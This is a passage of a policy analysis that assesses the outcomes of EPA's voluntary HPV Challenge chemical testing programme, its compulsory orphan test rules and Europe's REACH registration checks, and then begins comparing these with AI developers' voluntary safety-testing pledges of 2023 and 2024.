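The Challenge's first sign-up round also covered about 40 percent of its list, or 1,100 chemicals, but companies almost doubled that number by December 2000, while EPA was threatening to order tests on the rest and EDF was publicising the results. The trade associations ran the Extended HPV Program without much involvement from EPA or EDF, and sponsorship stopped at 40 percent. The comparison suggests that outside pressure had mattered, although the two programmes also differed in the chemicals they covered and in their requirements for sponsors.

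In December 2000, on the day it published the details of the Challenge, EPA also announced a pilot of another voluntary programme for chemicals that might harm children. In *Voluntary Children's Chemical Evaluation Program* (2000), it asked the makers of 23 chemicals to volunteer within six months. EPA had chosen the chemicals because monitoring studies had found them in human tissue. Unlike the Challenge, the pilot was meant to produce evidence on exposure as well as hazard, so that the public could better understand the risks to children.

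This far smaller programme did not succeed either. EPA's inspector general, the agency's internal watchdog, concluded in 2011 that it had not achieved its goals for protecting children's health. Some companies had declined to supply further data, and EPA had not used its legal powers to make them do so.

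## How good the data were and what EPA did with them

By July 2007, EPA and EDF had between them reviewed 404 of the sponsors' test plans. For 336 of these (83 percent), at least one of the two thought the sponsor needed, or might need, to do more testing or supply more information. EPA later checked data sets that sponsors had called final and found gaps in about 30 percent of them. By spring 2009, EPA had ranked the risks of only about 220 chemicals, and it suspended that work in June.

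### What the reviewers found

Denison gives separate figures for each reviewer and reports how often they rejected a sponsor's case for treating a group of chemicals as a category.

| Reviewer | Plans needing, or possibly needing, more testing or information | Proposed categories with a rejected justification |
|---|---|---|
| EPA | 206 of 373 (55%) | 34 of 114 (30%) |
| EDF | 304 of 388 (78%) | 50 of 126 (40%) |
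| At least one of them | 336 of 404 (83%) | 59 of 130 (45%) |
| Both | 163 of 344 (47%) | 17 of 101 (17%) |

The 83 percent figure combines objections of very different weight. Some sponsors had relied on unreliable studies or given poor reasons for leaving out a test. Others had left details out of a summary, a problem they might have fixed without any new testing. Denison calls the reviewers' concerns "serious" in one passage and "non-trivial" in another, and "non-trivial" fits the count better.

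The two reviewers also agreed surprisingly little about which plans were deficient. EPA objected to 55 percent of plans and EDF to 78 percent. If their choices had been unrelated, both would have objected to about 43 percent of the plans they both reviewed. The actual figure was 47 percent. They probably applied different standards, with EDF asking for more. Readers who doubt EDF's neutrality can rely on EPA's figure alone, by which more than half of the plans still fell short in some way.

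The 59 disputed categories would have held roughly 500 chemicals, at an average of nine each. The number of chemicals with doubtful estimates was probably smaller, because a reviewer might have objected to only one or two members of a category.

Denison concluded that sponsors had relied too heavily on alternatives to testing. He also worried that a company could accept a computer estimate when it was reassuring and run a real test only when the estimate pointed to a hazard. He proposed requiring companies to report every result from every method they used. He gave no example of a sponsor doing this, but the Challenge had no rule that would have revealed such a case.

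Animal protection groups had the opposite complaint about EPA's reviews. Bishop and colleagues found that EPA rejected 34 of sponsors' 76 arguments that the existing evidence, taken as a whole, made a test unnecessary. EPA also rejected 33 of 74 claims that a chemical was a closed-system intermediate, often without giving specific reasons. For the mononitrile category, it asked for a fish test even though the sponsor had cited several fish and invertebrate studies and a computer estimate, and had argued that the chemicals were unlikely to reach water in large amounts.

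EPA sometimes had grounds for requesting new tests. It requested them for 14 chemicals whose sponsors had argued that a longer study showing no damage to the reproductive organs was enough. In most of these cases, the sponsors' data did not fully meet EPA's criteria for skipping the reproductive test. Animal protection groups also found fault with the sponsors' plans. An early review by the Physicians Committee for Responsible Medicine, which had also criticised the Challenge's animal testing, found that sponsors had overlooked existing hazard data and failed to group similar chemicals.

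### EDF's falling grades

EDF also gave each plan it reviewed a letter grade. Two toxicologists, George Lucier and Hazel Matthews, assigned the grades and wrote EDF's comments. Both had held senior positions in federal toxicology programmes. On a scale where an A is worth 4 points and a C is worth 2, the yearly averages were:

| Year of EDF's comments | 2001 | 2002 | 2003 | 2004 | 2005 | 2006 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
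| Average grade | 3.4 | 2.8 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 1.8 |

Most of the decline came in the first two years. The average then held steady until 2006, when it fell below a C. The 2006 average is probably based on few plans, since sponsors submitted only about 50 between July 2004 and July 2007.

The grades have other limits. Both graders worked for EDF, and Denison does not describe their criteria. They graded only the initial plans, which many sponsors later revised. The later plans may also have covered less-studied chemicals, since a company with many good studies could file early, while one with few had reason to use all the time it had. Denison does not discuss this possibility. If it explains the decline, the later plans were still weaker, but not necessarily because sponsors had become more careless.

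### What a reviewer could do about a poor plan

Reviewers could post comments, but sponsors did not have to act on them. EPA could also publish its view of the final data, but it could not make a sponsor fix them under the Challenge. To compel a test, EPA would have had to make the findings required by section 4 and write a test rule.

Comments were therefore EPA's main means of influence, and it began to issue them late as the plans were getting worse. By March 2005, EPA had reviewed eight of a group of 61 plans whose 120-day comment period had closed, and none of the latest 48. It later caught up on some of these, but 31 plans were still waiting in July 2007, and EPA's comments on 21 of them were more than six months overdue.

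Sponsors could wait for EPA's comments and fall further behind schedule, or start without them and risk finishing their tests before learning that EPA thought they were the wrong ones. EDF appears to have reviewed all 31 plans that EPA had not, but it had even less power over sponsors than EPA did.

On July 14, 2005, more than six months after the original deadline for final data, EPA sent sponsors extra guidance on how to defend a category in a final submission. Many sponsors had already finished by then.

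Denison expected companies to run considerably more tests than they had first proposed if they followed the reviewers' advice. A later count by Bishop and colleagues suggests they did not. Sponsors originally proposed 334 animal tests, and the latest documents on file in January 2010 called for 349. The net increase was small because sponsors dropped some tests and refused about half of those EPA wanted to add. The count leaves out better summaries and non-animal tests, which sponsors may have used to answer other objections. But even after the reviews, the programme still relied mainly on old studies and estimates.

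### Sorting the chemicals by hazard

EPA planned to examine the submissions in two stages. In the first, a computer compared the results for key endpoints with fixed thresholds, taken mainly from an international system for classifying and labelling hazardous chemicals. EPA then placed each chemical in one of three priority groups according to how many thresholds it exceeded and by how much. By December 2006, it had sorted 755 chemicals:

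| Result of the automated sorting | Chemicals | Share |
|---|---|---|
| First priority | 213 | 28% |
| Second priority | 118 | 16% |
| First or second priority | 10 | 1% |
| Third priority | 142 | 19% |
| Could not be assigned | 272 | 36% |

The largest group was chemicals that EPA could not place. Some had incomplete data sets, and others had ambiguous results that a person would have to interpret. Many of the other assignments were provisional because EPA was still waiting for data.

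The first-priority chemicals were candidates for closer study. EPA had not established that they were dangerous in use, because it sorted them without considering exposure. It also accepted sponsors' data at face value, so a bad study could put a chemical in the wrong group. Even so, EPA gave first priority to 213 of the 483 chemicals it could place, or 44 percent. That result is hard to reconcile with the suggestion that companies already knew their high-volume chemicals were harmless.

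### Checking the data sets called final

In the second stage, EPA staff read the submissions and wrote a "hazard characterization" for each chemical or category. According to EPA's *About HPV Chemical Hazard Characterizations*, staff summarised the sponsor's data, judged their quality and completeness, and set out the hazards to people and the environment. They also searched public sources and included any evidence on cancer or damage to the nervous and immune systems, which the screening tests did not cover. EPA generally started with the first-priority chemicals.

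EPA had agreed to assess every chemical in the programme by the end of 2009. By June 2007 it had circulated five draft assessments, all based on final submissions, and had found gaps in at least two of the five. On September 10, 2007, it released its first full set, covering 101 chemicals, as UPI reported in *EPA issues list of high volume chemicals* (2007).

The total had risen to several hundred chemicals by spring 2009, when Denison reviewed EPA's progress. EPA added another 100 characterizations that September. Neither Denison's articles nor EPA's archived programme pages give a final total. EPA's *Hazard Characterizations* explains that the agency removed each document from its main list after using it in a risk ranking, so counting the documents there would not have given the total either.

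EPA said that about 30 percent of the supposedly final submissions it had reviewed still had data gaps. Denison wrote that EDF's analysis had found even more. These findings are better evidence of data quality than the reviews of test plans, because sponsors had already had a chance to respond to comments.

If 30 percent of the 629 chemicals with final data from direct sponsors had gaps, about 440 had complete data, which lowers the completion rate for direct sponsors from 54 to 38 percent. This estimate is rough because EPA's 30 percent figure refers to submissions, and one submission could cover many chemicals. The chemicals EPA reviewed first may also have had better or worse data than the rest.

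When EPA launched the Challenge, it promised to use regulation to fill such gaps, but Denison found that by spring 2009 it had not begun a single rule for that purpose. He also objected that EPA was rating almost all the chemicals with gaps as low or moderate hazards. One good study that finds serious harm can justify a high rating even when other data are missing, but a low rating depends on the missing studies. For instance, a chemical may look harmless only because nobody has tested whether it causes birth defects.

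### The assessment programme of 2008

In August 2007, under a partnership between the governments of North America, the United States promised to assess about 6,750 chemicals by 2012 and begin any needed action. About 2,750 were HPV chemicals, and the rest had lower production volumes. EPA created the Chemical Assessment and Management Program (ChAMP) to meet this promise. Under ChAMP, EPA would combine the Challenge's hazard data with exposure information and rank each chemical as a low, medium or high priority.

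The schedule was ambitious. *Detailed Information on the EPA Chemical Risk Review and Reduction Assessment*, a federal performance review, gives targets of 150 HPV chemicals in 2008, 340 in 2009 and 500 in 2010. Even if EPA met all three, about 1,760 would have remained for the last two years, or 880 a year. EPA received no extra money for the work in 2008. It used the new rankings to justify lower targets for hazard characterizations, and so gave up some of its checks on the data to draw conclusions from them faster.

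EPA expected new reporting rules to improve its information on exposure. In December 2005, Charles Auer, the head of its toxics office, predicted that the agency would learn which chemicals were in consumer products and how many workers came into contact with them. "We will have a better basic idea of the uses of chemicals," he said in *GAO Sounds Off on Chemical Regulation* (Black 2005).

The reports that arrived in 2006 and 2007 were much less informative. They covered only 2005 and came only from manufacturers and importers, who often do not know what their customers do with a chemical. Companies had to describe uses only if the information was "readily obtainable". Companies said it was not readily obtainable in about 20 percent of cases for commercial and consumer uses, and in 40 percent of cases when EPA asked whether a chemical was in products meant for children.

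Denison objected mainly to how EPA handled this uncertainty. In a screening exercise, wrongly clearing a dangerous chemical is worse than wrongly flagging a safe one. The regulator can drop a flagged chemical after some extra study, but nobody is likely to look again at one that has been cleared. He argued that EPA should therefore have required strong evidence of low exposure before giving a hazardous chemical a low priority. Instead, EPA gave such a chemical a high priority only if the agency was fairly certain that people or wildlife came into contact with it.

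By spring 2009 EPA had ranked 212 chemicals, not counting eight it ranked high because they lacked any hazard data. It ranked 6 of the 212 as high priority, 56 as medium and 150 as low. Only 3 percent were a high priority, although the automated sorting had put 28 percent of its chemicals in the top group for hazard. The two exercises measured different things, and a toxic chemical can reasonably be ranked low if exposure to it is low. But EPA generally reviewed the most hazardous chemicals first, so one would have expected more than six high-priority rankings.

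EPA's *About HPV Chemical Risk-Based Prioritizations* partly defends the rankings, describing them as initial evaluations that did not settle whether a chemical was safe or its data sufficient. A low priority could mean that existing regulations already controlled a known risk. EPA also used confidential reports that Denison could not see. By EPA's own definition, however, a chemical belonged in the medium group if more data might resolve uncertainties about its risk, so a chemical with important data gaps should rarely have been ranked low.

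EPA also planned no follow-up "at this time" for chemicals it ranked as low priority. For medium- and high-priority chemicals, it usually began by encouraging companies to volunteer more information, so it was again relying on voluntary action to make up for the shortcomings of the Challenge.

EPA's advisory committee on children's health raised concerns similar to Denison's in 2008. That September, a senior EPA official acknowledged doubts about the quality and completeness of the hazard and exposure data, according to EDF's *Environmental Defense Fund Expresses Serious Concerns about EPA Chemical Assessment and Management* (2008). The chemical industry supported ChAMP. It had long asked EPA to publish hazards only alongside information on risk, to avoid alarming the public.

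In its first year, the Obama administration ended ChAMP. EPA suspended the risk rankings in June 2009, which Denison (2009) welcomed. On September 29 the agency's new administrator, Lisa Jackson, announced a different approach to chemicals, and EPA's website soon described ChAMP as "superseded". EPA went back to writing hazard characterizations (Denison, 2009, *ChAMP “superseded”*). It had ranked roughly 8 percent of the 2,750 HPV chemicals it had promised to assess.

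### Whether the data could support a decision on risk

In June 2005, GAO reported that it was unclear whether the Challenge would produce enough information to determine the chemicals' risks. EPA had not yet adopted a method for deciding which chemicals to examine first. GAO added that even with complete data, EPA would still have to prove an "unreasonable risk" before it could restrict a chemical. It recommended that Congress consider giving EPA more authority.

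David Bennett, the lead analyst on the GAO report, told Black that December that it was still too soon to call the Challenge a success, because companies had not yet delivered all the data they had promised. Michael Walls of the ACC was more confident, saying that the programme would assure EPA that it had adequate information for "current risk management decisions".

Walls's claim went further than the screening tests could support. OECD governments had designed the tests for a first look at hazards, and the Challenge did not require data on exposure. Denison noted that the ACC itself urged caution in using the results because they were only screening data. The industry could reasonably say that the data helped EPA choose which chemicals to study, but not that they were enough to decide how to control one.

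Later judgements were no more favourable. *Toward a New U.S. Chemicals Policy*, a 2009 journal article, said that late, incomplete and poor-quality submissions had substantially limited the Challenge. GAO's *Toxic Substances*, published in March 2013, credited EPA with progress since 2009 in collecting data and starting risk assessments. But it found that most of the data collection had yet to produce results and that EPA might wait several years for much of the information. GAO was judging EPA's later efforts rather than the Challenge, but EPA would have needed those efforts less if the Challenge had supplied the missing data.

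### What the data led to

The reviews by Denison, by Bishop and colleagues, and by GAO do not identify any chemical that EPA restricted because of Challenge data, though such a case may exist. In September 2009, Denison complained that even for the chemicals of greatest concern, ChAMP had offered only more testing and assessment and had not reduced any risks.

EPA began to plan restrictions after it dropped ChAMP, and by 2012 it had published action plans for ten chemicals or groups of chemicals. Bishop and colleagues list two of these as high-volume chemicals: bisphenol A, used in plastics, and the nonylphenols, used to make detergents. They conclude that EPA's concern about these two did not appear to come directly from the Challenge. The best-known worry about bisphenol A is that it may disrupt hormones. The screening tests did not test for this, so they would have been a poor way to discover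 it.

Weak data were only part of the reason EPA restricted so few chemicals. By 2005, it had used its main power to restrict existing chemicals on five substances or groups of substances, most recently in 1990. Even with flawless data showing serious harm, EPA would have had to meet the standard of proof under which a court had overturned much of its asbestos ban.

EPA's performance figures don show that the Challenge itself reduced health risks from factories' toxic releases. The agency calculated an index of the long-term risks from these releases, adjusted for changes in production. For HPV chemicals, the index fell by 30 percent between 1998, when the Challenge began, and 2005. But from 2001 to 2005, it fell by similar amounts for HPV chemicals (about 27 percent) and for all chemicals on the Toxics Release Inventory (about 29 percent). This comparison is a weak test of the Challenge's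 effect because the two groups overlap.

Companies, state agencies and researchers could also use the data without waiting for EPA, which was one of the programme's original aims. EPA held a national conference for users in December 2006 and two regional workshops in 2007. It also paid several organisations to try out the database. They had trouble with the format because the database often held several studies of the same effect without indicating which was best, and sponsors had reported results in different units, sometimes even for the same chemical.

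The clearest practical result was that sponsors in the Challenge agreed to 75 of the extra animal tests that EPA requested, including 44 that screened for harm to reproduction or development. In September 2009, EPA announced that it would also write test rules for chemicals whose sponsors had promised data but never delivered them.

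## Compulsory testing: the fallback for unsponsored chemicals, and how it compares

EPA had promised to order tests on the chemicals that nobody sponsored. By the end of 2011 it had issued three rules ordering tests on no more than 50 of them. A fourth rule, for the last 45, apparently never took effect. The European Union meanwhile made basic data a condition of selling a chemical. Companies filed the data, but German government scientists found many of the files deficient.

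### The orphan test rules

EPA's first proposed rule, in December 2000, covered 37 chemicals. Environmental Defense pointed out that this was only 5 percent of the chemicals then without a sponsor. The Synthetic Organic Chemical Manufacturers Association, a trade group, asked why EPA had picked these 37 when several hundred others also had high production and significant worker exposure. EPA replied that it had looked for chemicals with substantial worker exposure, gaps in the public data and no sponsor, and had left out any that food law treated as generally safe.

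When EPA issued the final rule in March 2006, it ordered tests on only 17 of the 37 chemicals. More recent figures no longer showed substantial production of some of the other 20, and companies had volunteered to sponsor the rest. EPA later dropped one more chemical. Manufacturers of the remaining 16 had until May 2007 to submit the data. Those 16 were 6 percent of the 265 orphans that Denison counted that year.

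EPA then issued two more rules. EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Second Group of Chemicals* (2008) proposed tests on 19 chemicals, and EPA's final rule of the same title (2011) came out that January. EPA's *Testing of Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Third Group of Chemicals* (2010) proposed the next round of tests, and EPA's final version (2011) required tests on 15 chemicals.

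| Group | Proposed | Final rule | Years between | Chemicals EPA ordered tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | December 2000 | March 2006 | 5.2 | 17, later 16 |
| Second | July 2008 | January 2011 | 2.5 | At most 19 |
| Third | February 2010 | October 2011 | 1.7 | 15 |
| Fourth | October 2011 | None in the federal code | – | None |

In June 2011, EPA announced that it had received test results on HPV chemicals under the orders. But in September 2010 it had withdrawn two other proposed test rules, one for four chemicals common at hazardous waste sites and another for 21 air pollutants, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Withdraws Two Proposed Rules That Would Have Required Toxicity Tests* (2010).

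In its proposal for the fourth rule, *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2011), EPA explained what had happened to all the orphans. It counted 508, almost twice Denison's 265. The difference probably comes from chemicals whose production had fallen below a million pounds a year, which Denison left out in 2007.

By 2011, 405 of EPA's 508 orphans were no longer HPV chemicals. Of the remaining 103, EPA had included 63 in one of the first three rules or had obtained adequate data on them another way. The other 40 still needed attention, and EPA added five chemicals whose sponsors had withdrawn, for a total of 45.

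So four-fifths of the orphans had left the programme because companies made less of them, and they may not have been tested. Some may later have returned to high-volume production, or never have dropped below it. Denison and Tracy argued in *No orphan left behind*, a blog post for EDF, that companies reported their production too rarely and with too many gaps for EPA to be sure.

### Why the rules took so long

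For each chemical, EPA had to make the findings that section 4 required, including that exposure was substantial. Under its 1993 policy, substantial exposure normally meant exposure of at least 1,000 workers, 10,000 consumers or 100,000 members of the general public. EPA often had to find out how many workers handled a chemical, although each manufacturer knew the rough number for its own workforce.

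EPA also had to decide which tests to order, so it searched for existing studies and listed the missing tests for each chemical rather than requiring the full SIDS set for all of them. It gave the public 120 days to comment on the first rule, twice the usual period. Twenty-four companies and organisations sent comments, as did many private citizens, and EPA did not finish its written response until May 2005. Denison adds that the agency had to prepare an economic analysis and get approval from the White House's Office of Management and Budget.

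These requirements explain only part of the delay, because the second and third rules also had to meet them and took far less time. By then, EPA had more practice and more evidence. In August 2006 it had ordered the manufacturers of 243 unsponsored chemicals to submit unpublished studies and information on production and exposure. It later withdrew 35 chemicals from the order, but by July 2007 it had received more than 160 reports on production and exposure.

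This was the two-step method industry representatives had recommended to GAO and EPA officials had called slow and costly. The later rules suggest that the recommendation had some merit. If EPA had started collecting the information in 1999, it could probably have written its first test rules sooner and covered more chemicals.

### What the delay did to the threat

Sponsors had until the end of 2005, on the most generous reading of their deadlines, to submit final data. By then EPA had not ordered a single test on an orphan, so a sponsor tempted to miss its deadline could see that companies that had not volunteered had not been made to test either. The rules were also aimed at orphans, so except for the five withdrawn sponsorships, they did not cover companies that had volunteered and then failed to submit the data they promised.

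Refusing to volunteer turned out to be a good bet. At most 50 of EPA's 508 orphans, about 10 percent, came under a final test rule. In the worked example of Segerson and Miceli's model, a company that expects a 10 percent chance of a rule refuses even when it already holds most of the studies. Only 103 orphans stayed in high volume, so a company that was sure its chemical would be one of them faced a higher chance of a rule, but still no more than about one in two. Either way, the company could put off the cost of testing for years.

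The threat of compulsory testing had more force once EPA named particular chemicals. Companies came forward to sponsor some of the 37 after seeing them in the proposed rule. They had good reason to, because a test rule was stricter than the Challenge. A company under the rule could submit an existing study but could not estimate a result from similar chemicals. EPA had considered allowing such estimates but decided that judging them might take several rounds of rulemaking. It also said that neither its staff nor the commenters had found a case among the 17 chemicals where the method would work.

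A faster series of proposals might therefore have brought in more sponsors, even if EPA had finalised few of them. EPA got far more data by asking for it than by ordering it. By July 2007 sponsors had submitted final data on 959 chemicals from the original list, while EPA had ordered tests on 16.

### The last 45 chemicals

In October 2011, EPA tried a new approach for the last 45 chemicals. It proposed a test rule for 23 of them and a "significant new use rule" for the other 22, for which it could not yet show enough exposure to require tests. A significant new use rule lists uses that would count as new for a chemical. A company must notify EPA at least 90 days before starting any of them, and EPA can restrict or prohibit the use before it begins. For the 22 chemicals, EPA listed any use in a consumer product and any use likely to expose 1,000 or more workers at a single company.

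EPA paired the rules so that a chemical could move from one to the other. Suppose EPA proposed tests on a solvent, and the manufacturer showed that only 300 workers handled it and no consumer product contained it. Under the earlier rules, EPA would have dropped the solvent, and the manufacturer could later have sold it to millions of people in a household cleaner without telling the agency. Under the paired rules, EPA would move the solvent to the second list, and the manufacturer would have to notify the agency before selling the cleaner. If comments showed that one of the 22 chemicals was already widely used, EPA would consider a test rule for it.

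This made it much less useful for companies to argue that exposure was low. They could still avoid testing that way, but only by accepting a limit on how they used the chemical.

The second rule also had gaps. Notices did not have to include test results, and EPA would count workers at each company separately. Ten companies that each exposed 200 workers would therefore not have to notify anyone, although the total of 2,000 was twice the number that normally justified a test rule.

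Denison and Tracy, along with 15 other environmental and health organisations, supported the proposal but asked EPA to go further by requiring notice of new uses for the chemicals it had dropped from earlier test rules and for those whose production had reportedly fallen. They also wanted test rules for sponsored chemicals that still lacked basic data, which would have given EPA a way to act against sponsors that broke their promises.

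EPA took comments until January 2012 and announced a public meeting that April in *Certain High Production Volume Chemicals; Test Rule and Significant New Use Rule* (2012). The 23 chemicals do not seem to have got any further. The Code of Federal Regulations' *40 CFR Part 799*, which contains EPA's test rules, had sections for the first three groups in 2026 but none for a fourth. New-use rules are in a different part of the code, so Part 799 does not show what happened to the other 22 chemicals.

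### What *Toxic Ignorance* had proposed

EDF first asked for voluntary testing, but Roe and colleagues had also proposed changing the law so that any high-volume chemical without a minimum set of screening data would start to lose its legal advantages after a grace period. They wanted the government to define that minimum set, and to use the OECD's set in the meantime so that nobody could gain time by arguing over the definition.

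The mildest proposal was to publicize releases of unscreened chemicals. Roe and colleagues wanted an "Unknowns Release Inventory" to list these releases, alongside the existing Toxics Release Inventory. It would start with chemicals made at more than a million pounds a year and extend in stages to those above 10,000 pounds. A manufacturer could get its chemical off the list by publishing the screening data.

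They based this idea on the record of the existing inventory. Reported releases fell by 44 percent between 1988 and 1994, although the law required companies only to disclose them. Lower output is unlikely to explain the drop, since production of basic industrial chemicals rose by 18 percent between 1987 and 1992. Executives at several companies said they had cut emissions because they saw the totals.

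A list of unscreened chemicals would probably have been less effective at prompting tests of the most hazardous ones. A manufacturer that expected reassuring results would test its chemical to get it off the list, but one that suspected its chemical caused birth defects might rather leave it listed as unscreened than publish a study confirming the suspicion.

Other proposals would have changed a chemical's legal status:

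- **Testing by default.** EPA would no longer have to justify a test. Testing would be automatic unless the agency found it unnecessary.
- **Loss of existing status.** The law would treat an unscreened chemical as new, so it would have to go through EPA's review of new chemicals.
- **Loss of trade secrets.** A company could no longer keep information about the chemical confidential under any law.

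Treating old chemicals as new would have achieved little on its own, since a company could file a notice for a new chemical without any toxicity data. Roe and colleagues acknowledged that the review would need adjusting. Losing trade secrets was a more direct penalty, though it would have hurt a company with a secret process far more than one that made a common solvent.

Roe and colleagues' strongest proposal was an automatic sanction. Congress would set a deadline, after which nobody could make, sell or release a chemical that lacked the required data. EPA could exempt chemicals that did not need testing, but the ban would take effect without any action by the agency. They considered this essential, writing that the sanction "must not depend on agency initiative".

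Under section 4, a company could keep selling an untested chemical while EPA gathered evidence, answered comments and defended itself in court, so the company benefited from delay. Under an automatic ban, it would lose sales until it produced the data. The Challenge adopted the OECD's data set and public access to the results, but none of these penalties.

### Whether compulsion did better in Europe

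The European Union adopted a similar sanction in 2006 in REACH, a law whose name stands for Registration, Evaluation, Authorisation and Restriction of Chemicals. A company that makes or imports a tonne or more of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and include data on its properties in the registration. Under this rule, which has the slogan "no data, no market", a company without a registration may not make the substance in the EU or sell it there.

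The amount of data companies must supply depends on the tonnage. At higher tonnages, they must supply more than the Challenge asked for, including data on whether a chemical builds up in living things and, for many chemicals, an exposure assessment. They can replace a standard test with read-across, a computer estimate or a reason for not testing if they meet the law's conditions.

Scientists at Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment, working for the German Environment Agency, checked the registration files (dossiers). In two tonnage bands, they looked at the same eight endpoints: repeated-dose, reproductive, developmental and genetic toxicity, breakdown by living organisms, breakdown by other processes, bioaccumulation, and ecotoxicity. They classed the results as "compliant", "non-compliant" or, if they could not decide within the project, "complex".

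Springer, Herrmann and colleagues (2015), in *REACH Compliance*, screened dossiers for chemicals made or imported at 1,000 tonnes (2.2 million pounds) or more a year. In a later *REACH Compliance* report, Oertel, Menz and colleagues (2020) screened all the dossiers for chemicals between 100 and 1,000 tonnes, then examined a random 500 more closely to check the companies' reasons for not supplying standard tests.

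| | 1,000 tonnes or more | 100 to 1,000 tonnes |
|---|---|---|
| Sample | 1,814 dossiers | 2,053 dossiers screened, 500 checked further |
| Unit of the results | Whole dossiers | Entries for single endpoints, averaged over all eight |
| Failed | 58% | 24% |
| Undecided | 42% | 31% |
| Passed | One dossier | 45% |

The first column looks much worse mainly because a dossier failed if any one of its endpoints did, and most failed dossiers had problems with only one or two. If 24 percent of entries failed independently, 89 percent of dossiers with eight entries would have at least one failure (1 − 0.76⁸). Failures probably cluster in the weaker dossiers, so the true share is likely lower. Oertel and colleagues put it at 46 percent or more for the smaller-volume chemicals, because that many failed on ecotoxicity alone.

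Reproductive toxicity had the lowest failure rate, at 9 percent, but only 14 percent of its entries passed. The team could not decide whether the other 76 percent passed or failed. In 1997, EDF found no public reproductive toxicity test for more than half of the chemicals in its sample.

The companies used some of the same shortcuts as sponsors in the Challenge. Only 12 percent of the entries that Oertel and colleagues screened contained an accepted standard test of the registered substance. In 57 percent, the company had used a substitute or given a reason for not testing, most often read-across. When the team looked more closely at the read-across cases, 61 percent passed and 17 percent failed, usually because the company had not justified the comparison properly or had relied on an inadequate study of the similar chemical. The team checked only whether the justification met the formal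 requirements, so some cases that passed may still have been scientifically weak.

The German team applied its own criteria, which differ from those the European agency uses in its legal compliance checks, so none of these figures is an official finding that a company broke the law. The team's criteria were also stricter in some ways than EPA's. Springer and colleagues often failed dossiers because a study had not followed the prescribed guidelines, whereas EPA accepted many older studies that did not meet current standards.

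For the same reason, the German failure rates cannot show whose data were better. EPA found gaps in about 30 percent of the supposedly final submissions it had reviewed by 2009, but it was checking for less data, and a submission could cover one chemical or dozens. The German rates do show that gaps were widespread even under a legal obligation backed by a ban on sales.

The Challenge's voluntary design therefore does not explain all of its poor data. Under both systems, companies wrote their own files, had a financial reason to avoid new tests, and could submit a file before anyone had judged its quality. A ban on selling chemicals without data gives a company a strong reason to file something, but much less reason to file good data unless the regulator checks the contents and can act on what it finds.

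Other failures did happen because the Challenge was voluntary. Almost half of the sponsored chemicals had no final data in July 2007, and the orphan chemicals had no sponsor. A European company in the same position would have had to register its chemical or stop selling it. The European agency can also order a company to correct a deficient dossier, while a sponsor in the Challenge could ignore EPA's comments. Compulsory registration was better at getting companies to file and let the regulator demand improvements, but finding the deficient dossiers still required reading thousands of them.

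### EPA's power to order tests since 2016

Congress rewrote section 4 of TSCA in June 2016 through the Frank R. Lautenberg Chemical Safety for the 21st Century Act. EPA can now order companies to run tests without writing a regulation, and it no longer has to show first that a chemical may be dangerous or that many people come into contact with it. It can order tests if it needs the results for certain purposes, such as evaluating a chemical's risks or reviewing a new chemical, and it must explain why. EPA has used this power, as its *List of Chemicals Subject to Section 4 Test Orders* shows. But Congress did not adopt an automatic ban like Europe's, so an old chemical can stay on the market without basic data until EPA decides to act. The law firm Beveridge & Diamond reported in its *TSCA Mid Year Update* (2026) that, as of June 2026, EPA had not issued a test order since October 2024. The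 firm thought EPA was unlikely to order tests on five chemicals it had made a high priority in December 2024 until companies had submitted their existing studies. In May 2026, EPA extended the deadline for those studies by a year, to May 21, 2027, in its *Reporting Deadline Extension for the Health and Safety Data Reporting Rule*. Another law firm, Bergeson & Campbell, wrote in its review of 2025 that it was unclear when test orders would resume.

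## What AI developers have pledged to test and what they have published

In 2023, AI developers began promising governments that they would test their most powerful models for dangers and publish reports on them. No regulator could fine a company for breaking these promises, and the first promises set no deadline for the reports. Researchers checked 16 companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 and found evidence for an average of 53 percent of the promised actions.

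### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed voluntary commitments at the White House. Eight more companies joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple joined in July 2024.

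The text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments, and the first and sixth bear most directly on testing. Under the first, companies agreed to "red-team" their models, which means having their own staff and outside experts try to provoke dangerous behaviour. They had to do this for every major public release and give significant attention to five areas:

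- help with biological, chemical or radiological weapons
- help with cyberattacks
- the use of tools, including control of physical systems
- the ability of a model to copy itself
- societal risks such as bias

Under the sixth, they agreed to publish a report on each significant new model, covering its safety evaluations, its important limitations and the results of adversarial tests. Developers usually call this report a system card or model card.

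Companies kept a lot of discretion. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to publish, which is sensible for, say, a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen. But the text also set no test methods, pass mark or deadline for reports.

The July commitments were also narrow in scope, covering only models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". If one company released the world's strongest model in March and a competitor released a slightly weaker one in June, the July wording, read strictly, would not require red-teaming or a report for the June model, although it might be nearly as dangerous. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) notes that the September version covered any model more powerful than the company's own best. That would include the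 June model if it was the competitor's strongest yet, but not a weaker, cheaper model released alongside it.

The commitments carried no penalty for breaking them. AP's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that they did not specify who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. The White House called them "only a first step" towards binding obligations, and the companies meant them to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues came into force. President Trump later rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI, but nobody withdrew the commitments.

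### The Seoul commitments and companies' own frameworks

At a summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to let the British government's new AI Safety Institute test their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* cites a Politico report from late April 2024 that three of the four had not yet provided that access.

The next summit, which Britain and South Korea hosted in May 2024, produced a broader set of promises. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists the companies that agreed to them, and the government added more names in February 2025. The 16 original signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* also lists the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu among them.

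Each signatory promised to publish a safety framework explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models before and during deployment, and defining the level of risk it considered intolerable. According to Longterm Wiki's summary, companies pledged not to develop or deploy a model that exceeded that level. The frameworks were due by the following summit, in France in February 2025.

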